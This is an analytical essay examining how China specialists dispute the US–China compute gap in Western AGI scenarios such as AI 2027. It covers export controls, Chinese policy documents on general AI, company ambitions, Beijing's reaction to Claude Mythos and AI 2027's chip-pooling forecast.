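# China Specialists' Objections to the Compute Gap in Western AGI Scenarios

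## The scenarios, the compute gap and the specialists who dispute it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Since 2024, American researchers and AI companies have published several widely read scenarios describing how and when advanced AI might arrive. Most include a contest between the United States and China that depends on computer chips. The United States and its allies make the best AI chips and the machines that produce them, and Washington restricts what China may buy. In these scenarios, that keeps China behind. Analysts who specialise in Chinese politics, technology or industry have objected that Beijing has other aims, that Chinese engineers can do more with less computing power, that Huawei's chips are better than the scenarios assume, and that the timelines are too short.

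### Compute, chips and export controls

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, which are built to do the many parallel calculations that neural networks require. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same throughput. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as 0.5. The unit doesn't measure memory, software or the links between chips, so two stockpiles with the same total may differ considerably in usefulness.

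*Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists three uses for compute: training models, deploying them to users, and running experiments to find better methods. Training is the easiest to quantify. *AI 2027* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that it took about 25,000 GPUs. If each chip sustained a hundred trillion operations a second, the run would last about three months. With a fifth of the chips it would last about fifteen months, so a laboratory would have to wait or train a smaller model.

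The effect on experiments is less obvious and probably matters more to the argument. Researchers find better training methods by trying them out, and every trial uses chips. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, therefore argues in *2028* (2026) that better algorithms cannot replace compute, since a laboratory needs compute to discover them. *Why America Wins* (2025), a follow-up to the AI 2027 scenario by the same authors, models an extreme case in which the pool of research talent grows a thousandfold, every researcher is as good as the best humans, and the supply of chips stays fixed. In the model, progress speeds up by a factor of only 25. The model's settings are contestable, but the paper also reports that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour.

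Efficiency gains can offset a shortage of compute. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory with a quarter of its rival's compute could match the rival's present model in sixteen months, provided it adopted every efficiency improvement and added no chips. This rough calculation shows how a compute gap (the ratio of American to Chinese compute) might turn into a model gap (the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones). Estimates of the actual model gap are shorter. In May 2026 Anthropic put it at several months at least. The technology executive Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), put it at two to three months.

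Published estimates of the compute gap vary widely, largely because they measure different things. Some compare the number of chips made. Anthropic, for example, cites a comparison of product plans in which Huawei's 2026 output is 4% of Nvidia's, a gap of 25 to 1 between those two companies. Others compare the chips each country owns, including smuggled ones, or the chips its companies can access, including those they rent in foreign data centres. For access, Anthropic cites an estimate of roughly 11 to 1, which assumes that Washington first tightens its rules.

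Those rules are the export controls, American and allied limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China may buy. CNAS dates the first equipment controls to 2019 and the first AI chip controls to 2022, followed by tighter rules in each of the next three years. The equipment controls depend on a narrow supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has built. Without these machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older processes and, according to AI 2027, gets fewer usable chips from each batch.

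American export policy has both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped chip exports to most of the world. In April the Trump administration barred sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market to satisfy earlier limits, and in May it withdrew the Biden rule. Washington later permitted sales of the H200, but Beijing then required Chinese companies to seek its approval before buying, so China's shortage is partly Beijing's own choice. In spring 2026 Graylin cited remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China.

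### Four scenarios and their purposes

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (June 2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that American laboratories should guard their secrets far better and that the United States should build a large enough lead that it could use part of it for safety. He was writing before the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Silicon Valley with its R1 model, and he ranked Chinese models no higher than those of second-tier American laboratories.

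However, he did not expect a chip shortage to hold China back. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia used for its A100, and he thought that was good enough. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip on performance per dollar, though he acknowledged that nobody knew how many China could produce. He expected electricity to be the main limit on the largest data centres, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. He thought China's route to parity was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

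*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. It follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, towards AI that surpasses all humans, and it has two endings. The authors call it "not a recommendation or exhortation". In November 2025 they added that, when they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI but their median estimates were somewhat later. *Why America Wins* is harder to classify, because its authors would prefer that both countries stop racing but tell readers who care about the contest that nothing matters more than enforcing the chip rules. Kokotajlo's later *AI 2040*, which he discussed on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast, is openly a policy proposal.

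Around the end of 2025, OpenAI's newsletter *The Prompt* published *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, a planning exercise by Sam Brannen of the company's Intelligence & Investigations team. It describes four futures for the next two years, which differ in compute capacity and in how widely people and firms adopt AI. In "America's AI Century", the United States leads on both. In "The US Standard", American data centre construction slows, but trust and alliances keep American products ahead. In "China's AI+ World", the United States keeps adding compute while China wins customers on cost and customisation. In "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", relaxed controls, Chinese breakthroughs and an American slowdown give China the lead in chips, models and adoption. Brannen assigns no probabilities to the scenarios and never mentions AGI. He concludes that the United States has a clear path to lasting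 leadership if it does not underrate China.

Anthropic's May 2026 paper argues throughout that Washington should tighten its controls. Its two scenarios for 2028 differ in whether Washington has done so.

### The reasoning in four steps

None of these authors sets out the common argument in quite this form, and they accept its parts to different degrees. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. China wants AGI, or will want it once its leaders see what it is.
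2. Chips decide who gets there first.
3. China can neither make nor buy enough of them in time.
4. The lead will settle the balance of power.

The argument predates the scenarios. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), published by Transformer, argues that American fears of losing the race began with a 2017 Chinese government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, officials also began to believe that AGI was near, that it would come suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep a decisive advantage. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy and a former US government analyst, stresses another origin. Researchers worried about AI safety had proposed controlling computing hardware to prevent misuse by anyone, and between 2021 and 2022 the target narrowed to China.

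Aschenbrenner acknowledged that his view of China's aims was an assumption. He thought soaring AI revenues and trillion-dollar data centres would alert Beijing as surely as Washington, and that it was prudent to plan for a full Chinese effort. AI 2027 puts Beijing's awakening in mid-2026. The specialists object that Beijing wants AI mainly as a tool for the economy and the state. They point to the AI+ Initiative, the government's programme for putting AI to use across industry, services and administration, which, as Transformer notes, does not mention AGI. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, has since moved some way towards the specialists' view. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy of accepting a lag in models for about ten years, keeping it small, and using the country's strength in applications.

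Critics of the second step argue that talent and efficiency can make up for missing chips. Graylin points out that the model gap shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. This counts against the view that chips settle the matter, but it does not show that efficiency narrowed the gap, because Chinese laboratories also used loopholes in the controls, and Anthropic accuses them of large-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Graylin answers that nearly all laboratories distil and that American ones, whose models are closed, are better placed to catch it.

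The critics say that the scenarios underrate Huawei and that the export controls hasten the day when China no longer needs Nvidia. The two sides are closer than they sound, because much of their dispute over Chinese chips is about timing. Triolo expects the pressure on Chinese firms to ease as domestic supply grows, and Graylin still places Chinese chips one to two generations behind the best Western ones. AI 2027 estimates that China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, or in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. It concedes that China will be in a strong position if the "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, comes only in the 2030s.

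Aschenbrenner made the boldest case for the last step. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American advantage over Iraq in 1991, when a coalition with weapons decades more modern destroyed a huge army in a hundred hours of ground war. Anthropic makes a milder case. It rejects the idea of a finish line and describes a continuing contest, though it also thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would be enormously valuable. The critics answer both by pointing to diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or a military after its invention, which took decades in past cases. Graylin adds that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and that approving a new model for sensitive US military use can take more than twelve months. Triolo worries instead that a country might attack a rival's data centres, or China might move against Taiwan, merely because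 it believes the rival is about to win.

### The critics, and where they part ways

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has challenged Anthropic more directly than any other specialist. He translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI and wrote *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a book on how general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect national power. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026) applies that history to the company's paper. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution's China centre, told Transformer that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", including efficiency and adoption.

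ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast founded by Jordan Schneider, has published several writers on the question. *An anon asks the question* (2025) stages a debate between a Believer, who holds that China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic, mainly on government policy. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab asks what people mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China", since "AGI" has become a business buzzword there and even the name of a Shanghai bar.

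Triolo and Graylin, who have written together, both have commercial backgrounds. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China and holds posts at the Asia Society and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. This experience gives him real expertise, but it includes work in the trade that the controls restrict. The other side also has interests at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, and Aschenbrenner founded a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. The fund is now worth more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

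These critics disagree about how well China is adopting AI. Graylin believes that China leads in what matters most, deploying cheap and adequate AI on a vast scale, and that the United States is pursuing the wrong goal. Ding believes that China is behind in adoption, with a "diffusion deficit" and businesses that use cloud computing at half the American rate. Both reject the idea that a narrow lead in models decides everything, but if Ding is right, Graylin's warning to Washington is much weaker.

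Some people who follow China closely hold views nearer to those in the scenarios. CSIS's analysis treats the export controls as aimed at AI rather than semiconductors as such, because advanced AI systems need so much compute. Schneider, whose newsletter sided with the Skeptic on Beijing's aims, appeared in 2026 on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode called *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. An analyst can doubt that China is racing to AGI and still think chips will determine how far it gets.

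## Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

Nobody outside the leadership can check directly whether China wants AGI, so the scenarios and their critics both rely on speeches, plans, budgets and regulations. ChinaTalk collected most of the early evidence in its 2025 debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. It set a demanding standard for believers, who must expect AGI within years rather than decades, which would justify very large investments. The leading American laboratories meet that standard, and the debate is about whether anyone who controls money and policy in Beijing also does.

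### The record up to early 2025

The two characters agree that AI has been a Chinese priority for a decade. The Believer cites the semiconductor funds that began in 2014, the 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Xi Jinping's 2018 remarks on AI's importance. The Skeptic replies that officials in those years cared about facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. A widely publicized AI "megaproject" came to about $300 million, which the state divided among dozens of small research projects.

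In spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior Communist Party leaders, called for the development of 通用人工智能. 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general" or "for general use". The phrase can therefore mean artificial general intelligence, as in the scenarios, or general-purpose AI, a system such as ChatGPT that handles many tasks where older software handled one. The Believer thinks the leaders must at least have discussed human-level AI, since everyone was talking about it that spring. The Skeptic notes that party media usually explain major announcements, and points to an opinion article published a couple of months later in the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper. The article referred to the Politburo meeting and distinguished specialised AI from 通用人工智能, which it described as systems that can do several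 kinds of task and are at an early stage.

That is good evidence of what the phrase meant officially in 2023, but the evidence was nearly two years old by the time of the debate. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the same newspaper that the world was moving from "weak AI" to "strong AI". He called AI a commanding height in the competition between great powers. The Skeptic does not answer Gao directly and turns to budgets instead.

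After the Politburo meeting, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made 通用人工智能 a focus of a new funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 GPUs by 2025. CSIS estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000. A training run that took three months on 25,000 GPUs would take about six years on 1,024 of the same speed. Officials who expected AGI to decide the balance of power would hardly have planned on such a small scale. However, this was only one ministry's programme, and companies own China's largest clusters.

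The Believer's strongest financial evidence is a five-year, 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) programme that the Bank of China launched in January 2025. The bank's chairman called large models a strategic pillar of national security, and the launch event's co-chairs included the heads of Zhipu, a leading model developer, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The programme averages $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and its partners intended to spend on Stargate, their American data centre project. The money also has to cover chips, data, robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, and state banks tend to avoid risky research. The Believer answers that the chairman named computing centres as a priority, so a good part of the money might go into compute.

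The Skeptic's last piece of evidence is regulation. Baidu, the search company, demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for the internet regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence before opening it to the public. Licensing still takes some companies several months. The Skeptic concludes that Beijing will accept delay for the sake of control. This was persuasive in 2025 but is less so now. A government can hold back a product while encouraging the research behind it. When Washington ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep its most advanced models from foreign nationals, nobody took this as a sign that America had lost interest in AI.

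ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic because it found no crash programme, no central push and no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. It said a change would mean the government or major investors radically centralising resources and changing the tone of their public statements.

### From AI+ to the Five-Year Plan

The following year's policy documents mostly supported that assessment. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed instructions for the AI+ Initiative, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 but no mention of AGI.

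China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature received in March 2026 and which sets priorities until 2030, mentions AGI. After encouraging innovation in several technologies, including AI agents and robots, the plan adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis of the plan's passages on AI, reports that this was the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since the Politburo briefly mentioned it in 2023.

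The plan's phrase "explore pathways" commits nobody to a date or a method. In Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology research at a consultancy on Chinese policy, gives two possible reasons for this caution. Beijing may doubt that scaling up present models is the only route to more general AI, or it may not want to tie national strategy to a concept that experts still dispute. One participant in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, noted that the passage takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document and inferred that its drafters did not understand what AGI would mean. Another objected that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was the better translation.

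Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), an English report by the state news agency, translates the disputed phrase as "artificial general intelligence" rather than "general-purpose AI", which weakens the sceptics' case on translation. But the English wording doesn't show what the drafters expect a machine to do, and the rest of the plan concentrates on deployment, repeating many of the AI+ formulations almost word for word. The previous plan had treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research. At the same legislative session, the head of the state planning agency cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan of output by 2030, but nobody offered a comparable figure for progress towards AGI.

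Several specialists assessed the plan in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Paul Triolo found that it organised a broad industrial transformation around AI, and he noted the AGI clause almost in passing. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, thought it equally telling that official signals about AGI were so sparse and that there were any at all. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic research centre in Washington, warned against overstating the contrast with America. He counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and found military metaphors and talk of "fierce international competition" that resemble the language of Washington's AI Action Plan. Such language suggests that Beijing sees itself in a technology race, but it does not show that AGI is the goal.

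Kyle Chan drew the firmest conclusion, telling a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers do not aim at AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). He said they want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care, research and government, while the armed forces and security agencies want it for attack and defence. He said China is competing instead to make models efficient, get people using them, and build AI into physical products. He added that the United States would have the decisive advantage if compute and the race to AGI were all that mattered.

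Chan attributes these priorities partly to policy and partly to constraints, especially the lack of large-scale compute and capital. This explanation complicates his conclusion, because companies that cannot buy enough chips will work on efficiency whatever they would prefer, and a government that cannot win one contest has reason to emphasise others. Beijing's present priorities therefore may not show what it would do with more chips.

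### The case that AGI is already state policy

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that Beijing is pursuing both applications and AGI. His *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) describes one state system with two pillars. The first is deployment across the economy, which brings growth, commercial returns and political legitimacy. The second is frontier research, which brings control over core technology and, eventually, AGI that no foreign government can withhold. The two support each other under what the party calls 新型举国体制, the "new national system", in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies turn the results into products. If Johnson is right, the AI+ Initiative's emphasis on applications is not evidence that Beijing is indifferent to AGI.

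Johnson traces the goal through documents and speeches. The 2017 plan included 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that scientists should venture into AI's 无人区, its uncharted territory. At a Politburo session in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi called on the party to 占领先机、赢得优势, which Johnson translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Johnson takes this as tacit acceptance that AGI is attainable.

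Local governments were more explicit. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city issued measures in which it promised shared compute, open training data, ways to evaluate AGI, and 探索通用人工智能新路径 ("exploring new paths toward AGI"). Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and its 2023 competition drew more than 300 teams. Inner Mongolia also held a competition, and in April 2025 Shanghai issued a programme that divided the subject into five subfields.

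| Date | Official text | Wording | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | National AI development plan | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | data-driven general AI mathematical models and theory |
| Spring 2023 | Politburo statement | 通用人工智能 | AGI, or general-purpose AI |
| May 2023 | Beijing city measures | 探索通用人工智能新路径 | exploring new paths toward AGI |
| August 2025 | AI+ instructions | term absent | |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | explore development paths for general AI |

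Johnson is right on his central point that spending on applications does not rule out an interest in AGI, though some of the specialists write as if it did. The Five-Year Plan, which appeared five months after his article, partly supports his view because it brought into national policy a phrase that the city of Beijing had been using since 2023.

His reading of the national documents is more doubtful. Nothing he quotes from the AI+ instructions contains the term "AGI", and he supplies expressions of his own, such as "AGI-adjacent" and "applied AGI". He quotes the term from the 2017 plan but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it. He also cites a 2025 meeting at the industry ministry that called for 通用大模型 (general large models) and 行业专用大模型 (industry-specific ones). Here 通用 means the opposite of "specialised", as it did in the *People's Daily* in 2023. He says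 Xi's 2018 speech presupposes an ambition to build AGI, even though it never mentions AGI. By that standard, it is hard to think of a Chinese text on frontier research that would count against him.

### Robots, brains and a different route

The local programmes suggest another objection to the specialists' majority view: some Chinese institutions may be pursuing general intelligence by a route that American observers don't recognise. Shanghai's five subfields were embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Embodied AI means systems that learn and act through a physical or simulated body, such as a robot. Beijing's 2023 measures named embodied and brain-inspired systems as the new paths worth exploring, and the Five-Year Plan mentions embodied intelligence in the same sentence as AGI. The plan's section on brain science also includes the aim of building a brain-inspired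 general intelligence system.

Zhu Songchun, the computer vision researcher who directs the Beijing institute, is the clearest example. *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards General Artificial Intelligence", 2026), a profile, recounts how he returned from the University of California, Los Angeles in 2020 to found the institute. He then set up special classes in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua universities and took charge of a national laboratory for the field. In 2024 the institute presented Tongtong, a "general intelligent agent" in the form of a little girl, and the city government included it in its annual work report. Zhu's research combines vision, cognitive science and robotics in search of a single mathematical framework for intelligence. The state is funding work that its own institutions call AGI, and they mean more by the term than a versatile chatbot.

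If this route worked, the compute gap would matter less than it does in the scenarios, which measure progress by the training of ever larger language models. There is little sign yet that it will, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that many research programmes in AI's history would have produced AGI if they had worked. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, expects planners to bet heavily on robots, humanoids and brain-computer interfaces, but the full title of Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI* includes the phrase "a lot of hype". Chan treats embodied AI as an industrial race that suits China's strengths in electronics and manufacturing. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, built more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025. Officials have good commercial reasons to support such companies even if no robot ever becomes generally intelligent.

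### What the companies want

The evidence is much clearer for China's leading developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said AGI is the company's destination. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai), spoke of research on superintelligence and of planning for AGI on the basis of large models. In early 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made a commercial case for AGI, arguing that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up about half of global economic output. He defined AGI as AI that could perform more than 80% of human capabilities. By that September, he was calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

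Statements like these warrant some skepticism. "AGI" has become a business buzzword in China, as Zilan Qian observed, and executives raising money or selling cloud services have reasons to use it, though not all do. Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to reach it, and Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI stopped developing foundation models.

DeepSeek's conduct is better evidence of whether it is pursuing AGI than its slogans are. *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (Li, 2026) relays a Chinese press report from July that makes the claim in the title. In early 2025, the company could afford this choice because its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, paid for everything. Belief in AGI also extends beyond founders. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek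 researcher who writes kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. Liu expected that within a year AI would write kernels as well as he could. He kept working because he thought rivals would build such systems whether he did or not, and he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced ones. American researchers often justify their work in much the same way.

These companies had far less money than their American rivals. According to ChinaTalk's debate, Alibaba and Tencent had invested $341 million in Zhipu, and Alibaba had invested $1 billion in Moonshot, compared with the $14 billion Microsoft had put into OpenAI. A year later, Chan contrasted Alibaba's plan to spend $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Several state-led funds did invest in Zhipu in March 2025, but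 that is ordinary industrial policy rather than a national effort to build AGI.

### Whether the scenarios need a willing state

A scenario in which Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones requires only capable, ambitious companies, which China has. Several dangers the scenarios describe, such as the release of a powerful model that criminals can download, also require only such companies. The government's view of AGI matters in scenarios where China commits fully to the race, such as Aschenbrenner's and AI 2027.

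The effect of Beijing's full support would depend on what is holding the companies back. If they lack chips, the state can give them money, electricity and a larger share of the existing supply, but it cannot quickly make more chips. Beijing's intentions would then have only a limited effect on the compute gap. ChinaTalk's Skeptic argued instead that the bottleneck was belief, because China had enough chips for several very large clusters but nobody had gathered them. If so, a change of mind in Beijing could narrow the gap between the largest American and Chinese training runs fairly quickly.

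Chan describes a precedent in the chip industry, a Manhattan Project-style drive for self-sufficiency that accelerated in response to American controls, which cut Huawei off from TSMC and later restricted sales of AI chips. Beijing can clearly mobilise once it feels threatened, but its chip industry remains behind after years of effort, so mobilisation does not guarantee speed. A scenario that expects AGI in 2027 therefore needs Beijing to have moved early, while one that expects it in the mid-2030s can allow Beijing several more years of exploring pathways.

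The objection about Beijing's aims is thus strongest against the short scenarios, which leave little time for a late start. It is weaker as a general reassurance, because a government that treats AI as an ordinary tool today may change its mind after a sufficiently striking demonstration, such as the one Beijing saw in 2026.

### Beijing's response to Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In early July 2026, only certain trusted American organisations could use it. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about the model's capabilities and feared that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, said publicly that China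 needed its own Mythos.

Over the preceding month, the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and limiting who may fund AI start-ups. This account comes from unnamed sources, but other measures that year were public. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and in June the authorities tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology.

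The timing fits AI 2027's forecast of an awakening in mid-2026 surprisingly well, but the content fits less well. According to Reuters, officials discussed keeping technology in the country and supervising foreigners' money, but not a national project to build AGI. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether China also pooled its chips in 2026, as AI 2027 predicted.

In his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed societies by spreading through them. He also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", and insisted that AI must always remain under human control. The comparisons support the specialists' view that he sees AI as a general-purpose technology, but his question suggests that he also expects something stranger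 than improved industrial software.

Around the same time, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large model that anyone can download. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published the day after Xi's speech, found no sign that officials had examined the model closely before the release. It then described three scenarios in which a Chinese model, a fictional Z.ai system called GLM 6, matches Mythos. In the first, the company releases it freely and the government copes with the consequences. In the second, ministries and trusted companies get access months before the public. In the third, the state keeps the full model for itself and the public gets a weakened version. The scenarios were exercises in preparedness, and co-authors Jordan Schneider and Irene Zhang disagreed about the odds. Schneider gave the staged release 65% and the state-held model 15%. Zhang thought the state-held model most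 likely, at 45%, and pointed to China's history of hidden strategic projects.

Real officials meanwhile became more open about their fears. In August, Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, described a government that championed open AI in public but worried in private about one closed American model. By 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published a signed article in the internet regulator's journal that named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Stan (2026) points out in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen gave no example of an attack. Chen listed cyber conflict second among six dangers, after AI's effect on political security.

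On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Chan Ho-Him (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. Models could also be restricted if they have certain world-leading capabilities or at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Kimi K3 meets the size threshold, with 2.8 trillion. Two months earlier, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), had celebrated the model's free release as a Chinese contribution to the world.

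The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. That is hard to reconcile with a threshold that covers China's best models. By the autumn, at least some ministries regarded frontier AI as a strategic asset, a larger change than ChinaTalk's Skeptic would have predicted in early 2025. This meets half of ChinaTalk's test. The official tone had changed, but the change was about security and control, and none of these measures committed the state to building AGI. The draft also exempted access through application programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so Chinese companies could keep selling customers abroad the use of their best models over the internet without giving them copies.

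## AI 2027's forecast that China would pool its chips in 2026

AI 2027 forecast that alarm in Beijing would lead China to pool its chips in 2026. At the start of the chapter "Mid 2026: China Wakes Up," China holds about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, made up of smuggled Taiwanese chips, older purchased chips, and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent, the fictional Chinese leader, trails OpenBrain by about six months. The General Secretary distrusts software companies and would rather build up manufacturing, but he commits fully to AGI after hawks in the party warn him that he can't ignore it any longer.

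In AI 2027's scenario, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in 2026. Companies start sharing information at once, and over the next year the best researchers move into a collective led by DeepCent, where they share algorithms, data and chips. The state sets up a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant, with an enormous data centre and secure housing for staff. The collective already uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone.

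AI 2027 forecast that China would pool its scattered AI chips into one project in 2026. This pooling explains much of why the race stays close in the scenario.

### How pooling shrinks the gap

*Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China about 15% and everyone else 10%, and it forecast that these shares would hold through 2027. That is a national gap of 5 to 1. Yet the paper also forecast that Chinese models would trail American ones by only three to six months, which looks odd given that gap.

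AI 2027's explanation is that a single project produces a model, and no American project has anything like 75% of the world's chips. Google, which probably had the most compute of any company, had about 15% and did not use all of it for AI. OpenAI had 5–10%. AI 2027 estimated that the leading American company might reach 15–20% by 2026 or 2027. If China meanwhile put 10% of the world total into a single project, the leading American project would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute.

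The general rule is:

project gap = national gap × (leading US project's share of US chips ÷ leading Chinese project's share of Chinese chips)

AI 2027 forecasts that the leading American developer will hold 20–27% of American chips and the Chinese project will hold 67% of Chinese chips. Dividing the American share by the Chinese share gives 0.3 or 0.4, so a 5 to 1 American advantage in total chips becomes an advantage of 1.5 or 2 to 1 for the leading American developer over the Chinese project.

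CSIS similarly argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals do. It thought China had access to enough GPUs to match the largest American training cluster at the time, xAI's 100,000 or so in Memphis, and perhaps to keep up as American laboratories moved towards 300,000–500,000. If trends continue, training one frontier model will take millions of GPUs by 2030. A country short of chips would then have to pool them just to train one.

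*AI 2027* gives the collective half of China's chips in mid-2026, while its follow-up, *Why America Wins*, gives it two thirds. China has 12% of world compute, so half is only 6%, and the American leader would still have 2.5 to 3.3 times as much. The two shares nearly match once new chips are counted, because *AI 2027* sends four fifths of those to the collective. If China's stock doubled over the following year, the collective would have 65% of China's total.

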